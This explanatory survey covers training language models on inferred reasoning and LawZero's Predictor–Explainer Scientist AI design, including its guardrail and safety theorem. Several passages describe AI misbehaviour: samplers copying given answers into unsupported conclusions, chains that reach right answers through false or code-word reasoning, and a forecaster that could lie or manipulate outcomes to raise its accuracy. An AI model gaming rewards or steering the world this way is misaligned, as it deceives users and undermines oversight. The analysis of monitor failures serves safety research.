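Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the approach behind OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, uses a program to compare the model's final answer with the correct one, so the score for a given answer doesn't depend on θ. BoLT scores a thought by how probable it makes an existing text under the model itself, without any external check on the reasoning. BoLT can therefore learn from any document, but it rewards thoughts that help predict what people write, even when what they write is false.

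One network acts as both world model and sampler, and a marker in the input selects the role. A round of BoLT has three steps:

1. The sampler sees a passage and its preceding text, and writes four thoughts.
2. Each thought gets the weight p_θ(z | x) p_θ(y | x, z) / q(z | x, y), as in reweighted wake-sleep, and BoLT picks one thought with probability proportional to its weight.
3. A fresh copy of the base model trains on the text and the chosen thoughts, and becomes the model for the next round.

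The base model was TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. It first trained on 240 million tokens (word-pieces) of mathematical web text with thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. BoLT then ran for four rounds, each using the same starting model and the same 1.92 billion tokens of text, so any gain had to come from better thoughts.

Ruan and colleagues plot the scores for each round instead of listing them. The table shows where the gains stopped.

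| Measure | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of new mathematical text | Improved through round four |
| MATH, examples in the prompt | Improved through round three |
| MATH, after fine-tuning | Improved through round four |
| GSM8K, examples in the prompt | Got worse over the rounds |
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning | Improved in round two, then levelled off |

On both GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, the BoLT models stayed ahead of models trained on the same text without thoughts. Ruan and colleagues suspect that GSM8K scores declined because training on so much mathematics made the models worse at understanding word problems. The likelihood the models assigned to general web text also tended to fall. In smaller preliminary experiments the gains stopped after round two, so larger models may be able to improve for more rounds.

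More computation in the E-step also helped. In the first round, increasing the number of thoughts per passage from one to two, four and eight steadily improved both the likelihood and the MATH score. In another experiment, each round used new text, and the latest model wrote better thoughts for it than earlier models did, an advantage that grew over the rounds.

The paper's highest MATH score, 25.4%, came from a model trained on thoughts generated by GPT-4o-mini, not from this loop. A model trained repeatedly on the same text without thoughts scored 5.7%.

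### One round with larger models

In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, but for only one round. They started with about 17,000 maths and coding problems and reasoning chains from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. They trained a reasoning model on these chains, along with a separate sampler that is also given the correct answer. The sampler generated eight new chains per problem. They used the reasoning model, now frozen, to help weight the new chains, then trained a final model on the original chains plus the highest-weighted new one for each problem.

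They compared two ways of judging whether a chain leads to the right answer. One uses the likelihood the model assigns to the reference answer, and the other uses a program that checks the model's answers. The table shows average scores on five maths benchmarks.

| Base model | Original chains only | Own likelihood | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.4 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 61.8 | 62.8 |
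| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.0 |

The outside check added less than one point in each case, so the model's own likelihood worked nearly as well here. However, both versions had a correct reference answer for every problem and started from chains from stronger models. The gain over those chains also shrank from about four points to less than two for the largest model.

Zhou and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward has the same bias towards easy questions as STaR. Its gradient for the chains points towards the posterior but weights each question by the model's accuracy on it. In GRPO, a widely used variant, the weight is √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. At accuracies of 80% and 2%, the weights are 2 and 1/7, so the easier question still counts 14 times as much.

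*ReGuLaR* (2026) replaces written reasoning with a shorter sequence of internal states and trains them with an evidence lower bound. The written reasoning serves as the observed data in this bound, so the states must make it probable. The shorter sequence could save computation, but people can't read the states to check them.

### Chains that leak the answer

A sampler given the answer can find chains for questions the model can't yet solve. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with the 4B model, withholding the answer from the sampler lowered the average maths score from 55.7 to 48.2. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) gives two reasons why sampling without the answer works badly. Few chains succeed on hard questions, and a correct chain can score poorly because its answer is worded differently from the reference.

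But a sampler that sees the answer can also copy it into its chain of reasoning. The exact posterior discourages this. A chain that just states the answer makes the answer almost certain, but the model is about as unlikely to write that chain from the question alone as to guess the answer. The chain's low prior probability roughly cancels its gain in likelihood.

Learned samplers still copy the answer they are given. Phan and colleagues measured this when they tried reweighted wake-sleep before settling on TRICE. Up to the final answer, the sampler's chains differed from the model's own by a KL divergence of only 0.61 nats. For the final answer, the divergence was 42.5 nats, which means the model would typically have been about 10^18 times less likely than the sampler to write that ending. The sampler had reasoned as if it had never seen the answer, often reached a wrong conclusion, and then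 added the correct answer.

The weights in reweighted wake-sleep contain this penalty, but normalising them removes any penalty that all the sampled chains share. If every successful chain has a pasted answer, the world model trains on pasted answers at full weight. It would then learn to write conclusions that don't follow from its reasoning, and the sampler's chains would start to look correct.

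Zhou and colleagues weaken the penalty in another way. Probabilities of long chains vary enormously, so they replace the ratio of prior to sampler probability with its average per token (the geometric mean). With this average, a penalty of 42.5 nats on a chain of 1,000 tokens would lower its weight by only 4%. To prevent leaks, they rely instead on how they train the sampler. They switched to the forward KL divergence after finding that samplers trained with the reverse divergence tended to leak the answer. With the forward divergence, the sampler learns from chains that the reasoning model generated without being given the answer, and the successful chains get the most weight. However, it gets no successful examples for questions that the reasoning model never solves.

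TRICE uses the hint only to fill its memory at the start. The GFlowNet sampler in the arithmetic and film experiments never receives the answer.

Phan and colleagues also found that reweighted wake-sleep could shorten the chains until they were empty. Suppose the model typically gives each token 98% of the probability that the sampler does. A 10-token chain would then typically have a weight of about 0.82, and a 100-token chain about 0.13. Rare chains with very high weights would balance this out on average, but a small sample seldom includes one. Short chains therefore tend to get more weight, and the model and the sampler both learn to write shorter ones.

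### Chains that raise the likelihood without being true

Even a perfect sampler would sometimes produce the false chain about numbers ending in 1, because the posterior gives it a probability of 0.3. Checking the final answer doesn't solve this either, since a random guess on CommonsenseQA is right 20% of the time whatever the reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that some chains with correct answers stated only that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option has it, without explaining why. When they sampled more varied chains for addition problems, more chains reached the right answer through wrong steps, and training on these eventually made the model's written steps meaningless.

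Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 people to rank chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. The participants were 30% more likely to rank STaR's chains above those from the untrained model, and 74% more likely to prefer them to chains written by people. The researchers don't claim this shows human-level reasoning, and people's preference for an explanation doesn't establish that it is true. Phan and colleagues also saw correct answers with bad reasoning, but report that this didn't seem to prevent improvement on most tasks. They did not formally evaluate the reasoning.

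For the problem 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the sampler trained with PPO repeated the sum, and the frozen GPT-J scorer gave this a log reward of −2.39. It gave the correct working, 8 + 7 = 15, 15 + 2 = 17, 17 + 7 = 24, a log reward of −11.72. The reward for the useless repetition was therefore about 11,000 times as high, so a sampler that matched these rewards exactly would write it that many times as often as the correct working.

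Hu, Jain and colleagues credit the GFlowNet's success to matching the whole distribution instead of concentrating on one high-reward chain. These rewards suggest that the correct chains in the replay buffer mattered at least as much. Without those chains, accuracy on three-number sums fell from 95.2% to 22.6%. The sampler seems to have done better than its reward, as with EB-GFN's images.

The film task shows a milder version of the problem. The sampler's most common reason for subjective sentences was that the text was "about a movie review", which it gave in 26% of samples, compared with 7% for objective sentences. The phrase doesn't state whether a sentence expresses an opinion, but it helps the scoring model choose a label, so it works more like a code word than an explanation.

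### Loss of diversity

STaR trains repeatedly on one set of chains and always picks the most probable next token, so it can memorise the set. Phan and colleagues found that STaR's final training loss was below 0.01 nats per chain on 19 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. At that loss, the model reproduces a typical training chain word for word with a probability of about 99%. It would then generate the same chains in the next round and learn nothing new.

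Voting, or taking the most common answer from several chains, helps only if the chains disagree, so the gain from it roughly indicates how much variety is left. On GSM8K, voting over 40 chains added 15.2 points for the model trained on human-written chains, 7.6 for TRICE and 6.6 for STaR. A scientist AI would likewise depend on disagreement between its sampled theories to recognise when it should be uncertain. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as prioritising accuracy, often while greatly worsening calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

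Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of a model's attempts. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that, given many attempts at a problem, a model trained this way can be less likely than its base model to solve it at least once. On the harder benchmarks, their method's lead over training on the original chains grew with the number of attempts, which suggests that the method kept some useful variety through its single round.

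## LawZero's design: a Predictor and an Explainer

Training on inferred reasoning can reward a false chain of reasoning for making a text or an answer more probable. LawZero's design for a Scientist AI tries to avoid this by building explanations from statements that can be true or false and estimating the probability of each. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the part that estimates probabilities the Predictor and the part that proposes statements the Explainer. The paper is theoretical and reports no trained Predictor. It specifies most of the system by the properties the system must have.

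### How the design changed

In the 2025 plan from Bengio and colleagues, the world model would propose theories and learn from real data. The inference machine would answer questions and could learn mostly from synthetic data that the world model generated. The inference machine would also help score the theories, so each part would depend on the other.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a version with a generator, which proposes hypotheses, and an estimator, which gives probabilities. They argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. A misleading argument from the generator does little harm if the estimator can judge it correctly, just as a mathematician can accept a proof from an unreliable source after checking it.

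The 2026 design keeps this division. The Predictor evaluates explanations, so its parameters correspond to θ, and the Explainer's correspond to φ. No separate network stores the world model, because the design treats a causal theory as another statement that can be true or false. Unlike the earlier world models, the Predictor gives probabilities instead of unnormalised scores. Normalising is easy because each query has only two possible answers, true and false. It is harder to average over everything the query leaves unstated and to keep the answers to different queries consistent.

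### Keeping claims apart from facts

Most text is written by someone who may be lying or mistaken. A language model trained to continue such text learns what people would write, including the goals and deceptions in it. LawZero's remedy, called contextualisation, is to rewrite the training data so that every record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of an executed program, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source wrote something, with details such as the date and place of publication.

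For example, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a true record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it is true that a particular person said it.

Whenever a query involves someone asserting x, the Explainer must include "x is true" as a latent variable among the statements it proposes. The Predictor must then give x a probability, even in fields such as history where the data contain few direct observations. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be central to the best explanations, because one fact can explain many records. If a drug works, that explains favourable reports from doctors, patients and rival companies, whereas one author's habit of praising drugs explains only that author's reports.

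They present this as an assumption to test. A false belief shared by a whole profession can also explain many records, and without measurements it may be impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right. The tests they propose include paraphrases, translations, and pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or about the fact.

The separation also depends on sorting the records correctly. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact but treats published scientific theories as communication acts, so someone has to decide which claims count as verified facts. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested using language models to label the data for a first prototype, with some human oversight, and Bengio replied that this was the plan.

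### The Predictor's target

The Predictor, written Q, takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability. Its target is the posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is the prior and D_n is a fixed dataset of n records. The prior covers causal models of any length, expressed in natural language, mathematics or code, and favours shorter ones. Allowing any length is meant to ensure that the right theory isn't missing from the start, as the soil was in the harvest example.

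Neither P_0 nor D_n depends on Q, so the target stays fixed. Training minimises an objective J(Q) that must be zero when Q matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues state this requirement but give no formula for J. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues had cited GFlowNet losses as examples of objectives with a single correct solution.

J can't compare Q with P_n directly, because P_n is infeasible to compute. Instead, it has to test conditions that the posterior satisfies, much as trajectory balance does. Some of these conditions come from the laws of probability, such as Q(A and B) = Q(A) × Q(B | A). But a Predictor could obey all of those laws and still be wrong about the world, so J also has to depend on the data and the prior.

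Part of the argument for accuracy is a result about overconfidence. With enough training, the share of queries on which Q is much more confident than the posterior (for example, 96% against 85%) should fall to zero. The proof is short because it assumes that Q converges to the posterior on the queries people will ask. Convergence is the main difficulty in joint training, and the result doesn't show how to achieve it.

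### Averaging over explanations

The Predictor can answer a query directly, with one pass through the network, or with the Explainer's help. The Explainer is a learned, amortised proposal model. Like the language-model sampler of Hu, Jain and colleagues, it generates explanations for a given query, but in the form of separate statements. The Predictor then supplies their truth values. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting average in words, and in symbols it is

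Q̄(y | x) = (1/K) Σ_k Q(y | x, z_k),

where K is the number of samples, and each z_k is a set of the Explainer's statements with truth values drawn from Q.

Suppose a field has a poor harvest, and a fungicide seller writes that a fungus is to blame. The farmer asks whether fungicide would restore next year's harvest. The Explainer has to propose the statement z, "the field has a fungus", because the seller claimed it. The two explanations are then that z is true, or that z is false and the seller blamed a fungus anyway.

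Apart from the letter, the chance of a fungus is 0.5. Sellers blame a fungus in 90% of cases where there is one and 60% of cases where there isn't. The probability of a fungus given the letter is therefore 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. If fungicide would restore the harvest with probability 0.8 when there is a fungus and 0.1 when there isn't, the averaged answer is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52.

With five samples, z would typically be true in three and false in two, which gives the same answer.

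If all of Q's probabilities were consistent, its direct answer would also be 0.52, and the average would be the same whichever statements the Explainer proposed. If the direct answer were 0.73, a difference of 0.21, at least one of Q's probabilities would have to be wrong. The Explainer is useful because a real network's direct answers may be worse than its answers to smaller, more specific questions.

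### Where the circularity remains

Now suppose the Predictor gives too much weight to the seller's claim and assigns z a probability of 0.9. The averaged answer becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, which matches the direct answer. Both answers are wrong, but comparing them no longer reveals the error.

Another comparison could still reveal the error. If sellers also blame a fungus in 60% of the cases without one, the probability of z can't be 0.9. But Q may have learned that sellers do this only 10% of the time. Its answers would then be consistent again, because 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and the error would show up only in other records, such as letters about fields that someone later tested for fungus.

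Joint training is therefore still circular, but in a different way. In GFlowNet-EM, the posterior changes whenever the world model learns. In LawZero's design, the true posterior is fixed, but training can approach it only through Q's evaluations of the Explainer's proposals, and those evaluations change as Q learns. The required J would be positive for the mistaken Predictor above. However, a practical estimate of J would reveal the mistake only if training sampled queries that exposed it, and the Explainer influences which latent statements those queries include.

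### Training without rewards for consequences

A system rewarded for accurate forecasts can do better by making the world easier to predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts his own team will lose and then throws the match. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an AI trained to maximise its future accuracy could lie to people now to get more computing power or make the world simpler.

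Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. The objective, the parameter updates and the choice among saved versions of the Predictor must not depend on the real, predicted or desired effects of deploying it. This rules out both reinforcement learning from users' approval and choosing the version that proves most accurate after release. It still allows rewards that depend only on fixed data, such as a theory's prior times its likelihood.

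The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. For example, a trusted system might make either candidate win an election by predicting that candidate's victory. Training therefore includes questions about what would happen if the system released a particular answer q. A forecast is self-consistent if

q = Q(y | x, releasing q as the answer),

which can have several solutions or none. Separate code, called the scaffold, chooses among the solutions by explicit criteria that people can audit. If people later observe the effects of an answer, they can add them to the dataset for a new training run, but the current run doesn't use them.

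The formal definition is a symmetry requirement: training must treat a Predictor and its reshuffled version the same way, for any reshuffling of future events that leaves the past and the prior unchanged. Bengio and colleagues imagine a marker that moves left or right along a line, where any probability the Predictor forecasts between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the actual probability. A Predictor could steer the marker to position +10 by forecasting "probably right" whenever it was below 10 and "probably left" whenever it was above, and every forecast would be accurate. A Predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't do this, because it would have to pull equally towards −10.

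The protection has limits. The definition allows a pull towards zero because it is symmetric. The requirement also applies to the training process, and a partly trained Predictor will usually have some asymmetric errors of its own. Bengio and colleagues say that the requirement is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and that more work is needed on exactly how it relates to the informal ban on rewards.

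One proposed way to satisfy the informal version is to train the Predictor's explanations of the past only on the fixed data, then train its forecasts on those explanations. No gradient would pass from the forecasts back to the explanations, so forecasting errors couldn't change them.

### The guardrail and the safety theorem

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 30% chance that answering would cause harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would raise the log-odds by about 3.75.

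The guardrail uses the same Predictor, so it fails if the Predictor underestimates harm. The safety theorem concerns Predictors whose deployment behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of a harm H above a chosen limit. At any step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues define these two quantities by grouping Predictors into bands with nearly equal values of J. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialisation. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous Predictors in any band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a thousand, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

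The proof applies these two limits to each band and adds up the results. Whether the bound is useful depends on their values, which Bengio and colleagues say can't be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors within a narrow band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it. Low-loss bands are especially hard to study because a randomly initialised network almost never has a low loss.

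They expect R_shell to be small because causing a difficult harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical turns of conversation with each of 100 users to cause such a harm. If 1% of Predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem does not assume independence. Bengio similarly argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

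An appendix to the 2026 paper gives a more detailed bound for a single band:

share of dangerous Predictors ≤ exp( K + K₀ + log N − dΨ ).

Here d is roughly the number of possible queries, N is the number of harmful patterns of error, and Ψ measures how quickly those patterns become rarer as d grows. K₀ accounts for a biased initialisation, and K accounts for any information about dangerousness in the gradients and other quantities that guide training. If d is enormous and the other terms are modest, the bound is tiny. But Bengio and colleagues assume that Ψ is positive, and they warn that dΨ could shrink sharply if harmful errors coincide with changes that barely affect the loss.

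### What the theorem excludes

The theorem defines danger by the posterior P_n, not by what would actually happen. Suppose the data contain no sign that a new chemical is toxic. A perfect Predictor would give a low probability of harm, and the guardrail would release instructions for making it. People could die, but this Predictor wouldn't count as dangerous, because its answers followed from the evidence. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also lists one-off honest mistakes among the risks the argument doesn't cover.

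It also doesn't cover people who misuse honest answers, or a prior or dataset that someone designed to produce harmful predictions. It leaves out adversarial queries, interactions between several Predictors, and agents built on top of the Predictor as well.

Even if the guardrail limits the risk of each answer, many acceptable answers can together pose an unacceptable risk. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.1, and the increases added up, the odds would be about 148 times as high. A safe deployment therefore needs a limit on total risk as well as on each answer. The paper leaves the method for setting the total limit to future work.

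The design also only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has learned. People can ask the Predictor about any statement in natural language and can inspect the Explainer's statements. But the network may contain information that it can't express as statements.

### Errors with a common cause

LawZero's papers don't examine in detail whether the Predictor and the Explainer could reinforce each other's errors by accident. The argument that follows is an inference from the design and the earlier experiments, not a claim from those papers.

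In the chatbot example, suppose the Explainer rarely proposes "this user is becoming dependent on the chatbot", because early in training the statement didn't seem to improve the Predictor's answers. The Predictor is then rarely trained to use the statement, so it still seems useless and the Explainer still rarely proposes it. The guardrail would underestimate the same kind of harm in thousands of conversations, even though neither part had a goal and training never rewarded harm.

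These 10,000 errors would have one cause. If 1% of Predictors had the underlying fault, and it was enough to produce every error, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be about 1%, not 10^−20,000. The appendix's bound has the same weakness because it takes d to be roughly the number of queries. A neural network answers all queries with the same parameters, so its errors can't vary independently across that many queries.

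The theorem would still hold, because it defines dangerous Predictors by their effects, not by how they arise. But there would be less reason to expect a small bound. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because no training signal favours dangerous Predictors. A loop between the Predictor and the Explainer could make one kind of harmful omission more common without any such signal.

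The design includes some protection. If people have written that users can become dependent on chatbots, the Explainer has to propose that claim when a query involves their statements. Training must also give some weight to queries about harm, and records of real cases would raise the loss of a Predictor that ignored them. The risk is therefore greatest for harms that few sources describe or that become evident only after many conversations. A shared error could also make the guardrail too cautious instead of too permissive.

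### What exists so far

The table summarises how much of the design the 2026 paper specifies.

| Part | Specified | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualisation | The two kinds of record | An algorithm for sorting raw text |
| Objective J | The posterior as its only minimum | A formula |
| Explainer | Its role, and the claims it must include | A training method |
| Consequence invariance | A formal definition | A training process proven to satisfy it |
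| Guardrail | The rule for withholding an answer | The definition of harm and the thresholds |

Earlier systems show that parts of the design work on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues cite DAG-GFlowNet as an early implementation, but it samples causal graphs with a fixed, exact reward and doesn't have to evaluate statements in natural language. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way and say that getting accurate answers about the effects of the system's own outputs remains an open problem.

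Before the 2026 paper came out, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a rough prototype was planned but not yet built. LawZero's *Research* page listed no trained Predictor on 25 November 2026, but the page also omitted the July 2026 paper, so it may have been out of date.

An early prototype might start from an existing language model, and training it further with the new objective could show whether it becomes more honest without becoming less capable. But the safety argument applies only to a Predictor trained from scratch, because a pretrained model may already have learned human goals. Bengio said LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for much more. He thought hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, but not for training at the scale of the leading companies.

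### Can it explore, and can it keep up?

Critics doubt that a system which only predicts can compete with agents. Science involves doing experiments as well as explaining existing data, and an agent can choose an action, observe the result and learn from it immediately. Wiblin put this objection to Bengio and added a practical one. Early language models contained a great deal of knowledge but were bad at using a web page, and they needed much more training to become useful agents.

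Bengio replies by separating prediction from the choice of what to observe. A good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reduce uncertainty between theories. Suppose two theories are equally probable. An experiment that would succeed with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other provides about 0.53 bits of information on average. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, it would provide only about 0.007 bits. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed training a separate sampler to suggest informative experiments, with a guardrail to reject harmful ones. People could then carry out the rest.

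This answers part of the objection. The calculation can compare known theories, but it doesn't count the value of an experiment that might reveal a theory neither people nor the Explainer have proposed. The Predictor also has to train again, or at least receive the new results as context, before it can use them. Bengio hopes to borrow methods for continual learning from other AI research. He also says the Predictor could learn practical skills from records of other agents' actions, without acting itself.

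The 2026 paper allows the scaffold to search databases, run code and use other tools. Tool use must make the current answer more accurate, and the results must be contextualised first. If the Predictor itself were trained on feedback from its actions, the safety argument would no longer apply.

The other criticism is that the design will arrive too late. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on agents, and Wiblin suggested that they might dismiss LawZero's work as a distraction. He also described an argument for improving existing systems instead. If simple fixes could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, a completely safe alternative would remove only another ten points. Bengio replied that the two approaches can be pursued together, and that even a 1% risk of extinction is unacceptable.

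He doesn't expect the Predictor to cost much more to train than other models, since it can use the same architectures and much of the same raw data. Using a Predictor to monitor another model of the same size would roughly double the computation required. He also thinks its structured reasoning could make it more capable than current models, but LawZero hasn't yet shown this.

A guardrail could be useful sooner than a full replacement for agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it would need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. But in 2025, he and colleagues had said that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it monitors.

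LawZero's longer-term plan is to build an agent from the same Predictor, using it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal without causing harm. Bengio says similar mathematics can support a safety guarantee for such an agent. LawZero describes agents as a current research direction, and the 2026 theorem doesn't cover them.

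## How errors reinforce themselves across the cases, and what checks them

In every system so far that trains its world model, one part learns from the other's output. The systems differ in what they sample and in how much of that output can be checked independently of both parts.

| System | What it samples | Does the reward move? | Anchor to reality | Main failure | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
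| Wake-sleep and its reweighted form | Hidden causes | Yes | Real observations | Clusters or branches disappear | Dreams, or several draws per observation |
| DreamCoder | Programs | Yes, as the library changes | Running each program | Early routines crowd out other solutions | About a day on 20 to 100 processors |
| EB-GFN | Whole objects | Yes | Real objects | Probability stays where neither data nor sampler goes | A second network |
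| GFlowNet-EM | Parse trees, image codes | Yes | Real sentences and images | Grammar symbols disappear | 23 hours, against under 3 for the fastest exact parser |
| VBG | Causal graphs | Yes, with the fitted strengths | Measurements | Shared strengths bias the scores | Refitting the strengths each round |
| DAG-GFlowNet, JSP-GFN | Causal graphs, with strengths in JSP-GFN | No | Exact scores on the measurements | The chosen model family may be wrong | Up to 2,220 extra sampled parameters |
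| STaR, TRICE | Chains of reasoning | Yes | Known answers | False reasoning reaches the right answer | Repeated sampling and training |
| BoLT | Unstated thoughts behind a text | Yes | Real text | Thoughts predict the text without being true | Four thoughts per passage |
| LawZero's design | Statements and their truth values | The target is fixed, but its estimates move | Verified facts, fixed data | A shared omission (inferred, not observed) | Unknown, as nobody has built it |

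The checks on these errors differ in strength. Running a program keeps most wrong explanations out of the library. A known answer excludes only the chains of reasoning that end in a wrong answer. Real observations are a weaker check still, because any explanation that makes the sentence or image probable will pass. The world model can therefore predict well even when its explanations are poor.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

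Suppose explanations A and B both give every observation the same likelihood, L. The world model has to learn only the prior probability of A, which starts at one half. The likelihoods cancel, so the exact posterior for A is also one half. The sampler, however, draws A 90% of the time.

The error is measurable at this point. The two rewards are equal but the sampler draws A nine times as often as B, so the average trajectory balance loss is at least 0.43, whatever the value of Z_φ. GFlowNet-EM's main grammar runs allowed M-steps at an average loss of 3, and a threshold that high wouldn't prevent the next step.

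The M-step sets the prior to the share of draws that were A, which is 0.9. The exact posterior becomes

0.9 L / (0.9 L + 0.1 L) = 0.9.

The sampler now matches the posterior, and its loss can fall to zero. The evidence lower bound has risen from log L − 0.37 to log L, but only because the posterior moved to the sampler. The data are no more probable than before.

Training on dreams reinforces the mistake, because the world model now generates 90% of them from A and the sampler learns to answer A 90% of the time. MCMC and random exploration would reach the same answer because they also use the new scores.

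If the sampler draws A every time, the M-step sets B's prior to zero. Dreams then no longer contain B, and a random visit to B receives zero reward, so B cannot return.

With a prior fixed at one half, the true posterior stays at one half. The sampler may keep drawing A too often, but the error remains detectable because the loss stays at 0.43 or more and half of all dreams come from B.

Data that favour B can undo a partial error. Suppose B makes every observation 1.2 times as probable as A does, and the sampler matches the posterior from now on. Each round then divides the odds of A by 1.2. If A's prior is 0.9, its share falls to about 10% after 24 rounds. If A's prior is 1, its share never falls, because B's score is zero however well B fits the data.

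### Fitting one world model instead of many

When A and B fit the data equally well, the data have the same probability under every prior, so they support a prior of 0.9 no more than one of 0.5 or 0.2. Maximum likelihood training still produces a single value, and the sampler's accidental preference determines which.

A posterior over world models would keep all of these values. If every prior from 0 to 1 starts out equally probable, the data leave that distribution unchanged, and averaging over it gives A a probability of one half. So the choice between world models that fit equally well is arbitrary because only one of them is fitted.

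However, this works only if the calculation averages over the unknown explanations. Suppose there are 1,000 observations and the sampler attributes 900 of them to A. Treating those draws as observed facts would give a posterior over priors centred on 0.90, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Although this is a full posterior over world models, it is tightly concentrated around the wrong value. One solution is to keep the reward fixed by sampling the prior together with the explanations, as JSP-GFN samples strengths together with graphs.

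Sampling world models as well makes the sampler's task larger, and it can still miss ones that deserve weight.

A protection that needs less computation is to add one imaginary example of each explanation to every M-step, which keeps every prior above zero. B could then always recover, but slowly. With 1,000 observations and an accurate sampler, the prior's distance from one half would shrink by 0.2% per round, so halving it would take about 350 rounds.

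### Four failures and the checks for each

Joint training can go wrong when the sampler lags behind a moving reward or has dropped modes, when an energy function lacks negative samples, or when dreams don't resemble the data. A check that works for one of these problems can be useless for another.

| Check | Lagging sampler | Dropped modes | Missing negative samples | Dreams unlike the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
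| Loss threshold before an M-step | Helps | Usually misses them | Usually misses them | Helps if measured on real data |
| Training on dreams | Helps | Helps while the prior is above zero | Needs the missing samples | Is the source of the problem |
| Paths from outside the sampler | Little effect | Help if they reach the mode | Help if they reach the region | Help if they explain real data |
| Short MCMC chains | Help | Rarely cross the gap | Rarely cross the gap | Help on real data |
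| More sampler updates | Help | Don't help without new paths | Don't help without new paths | Help only on real data |

A lagging sampler is the easiest of these to diagnose. The test is to freeze the world model and keep training the sampler. If the sampler's explanations change and its loss falls, it was lagging. The usual remedies are to train the sampler for longer before each M-step or to make the M-steps smaller.

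Reusing old results can make the lag worse. In the work of McNamara and colleagues, each sequential Monte Carlo search estimates p(x), the probability of the observation. Averaging these estimates over many searches gradually removes the bias that comes from dividing by a single rough estimate. But the average is useful only while p(x) stays constant, and every M-step changes it.

Dropped modes usually call for better exploration, but exploration doesn't help when the sampler's network can't represent the correct probabilities. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) describes a half-built graph that can become either of two finished graphs, depending on which edge the sampler adds. A common type of graph network can't distinguish the two edges, so it always gives them equal probability. If the correct shares are 90% and 10%, the sampler will still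 produce 50% and 50%, however often it visits both graphs. Letting the sampler's choice depend on how it reached the half-built graph solved the problem for every split tested. A loss that stays high on paths the sampler has visited often is a sign of this limit.

Missing negative samples, such as state c in the three-state example, are a problem only for energy functions. Dreams can't supply them, because drawing a dream already requires the sampler to sample from the energy function.

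Zhang and colleagues found that dreams from a poor world model can make the sampler worse. Measuring the sampler's loss separately on dreams and on real data can reveal this. If the loss is low on dreams but high on real data, more dreaming is unlikely to help.

### Why a good lower bound can hide missing modes

Most recent work on samplers addresses dropped modes. It often reports a second bound next to the ELBO, called the evidence upper bound or EUBO. In its simplest form,

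The EUBO is the average of log(score of z / q_φ(z | x)) over z drawn from the true posterior, and it equals log Z + KL(p || q).

The ELBO averages the same logarithm over the sampler's own draws. log Z lies between the two bounds, which are equal only when the sampler is exact. If a sampler covers half of the posterior perfectly and misses the other, its ELBO is only log 2 (0.69) below log Z. Its EUBO is infinite if it never draws from the missing half, and very large if it almost never does.

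A test on the Ising model shows this almost exactly. At low temperature, the spins on a 16 × 16 grid nearly all point up or nearly all point down, and the two cases are equally probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* reports that a diffusion sampler trained only on its own paths produced almost only one of the two cases. Its ELBO was 309.79, about 0.7 below the best methods' 310.47, and its EUBO was 377.92. With a replay buffer of earlier samples, the ELBO was 310.42 and the EUBO was 310.56.

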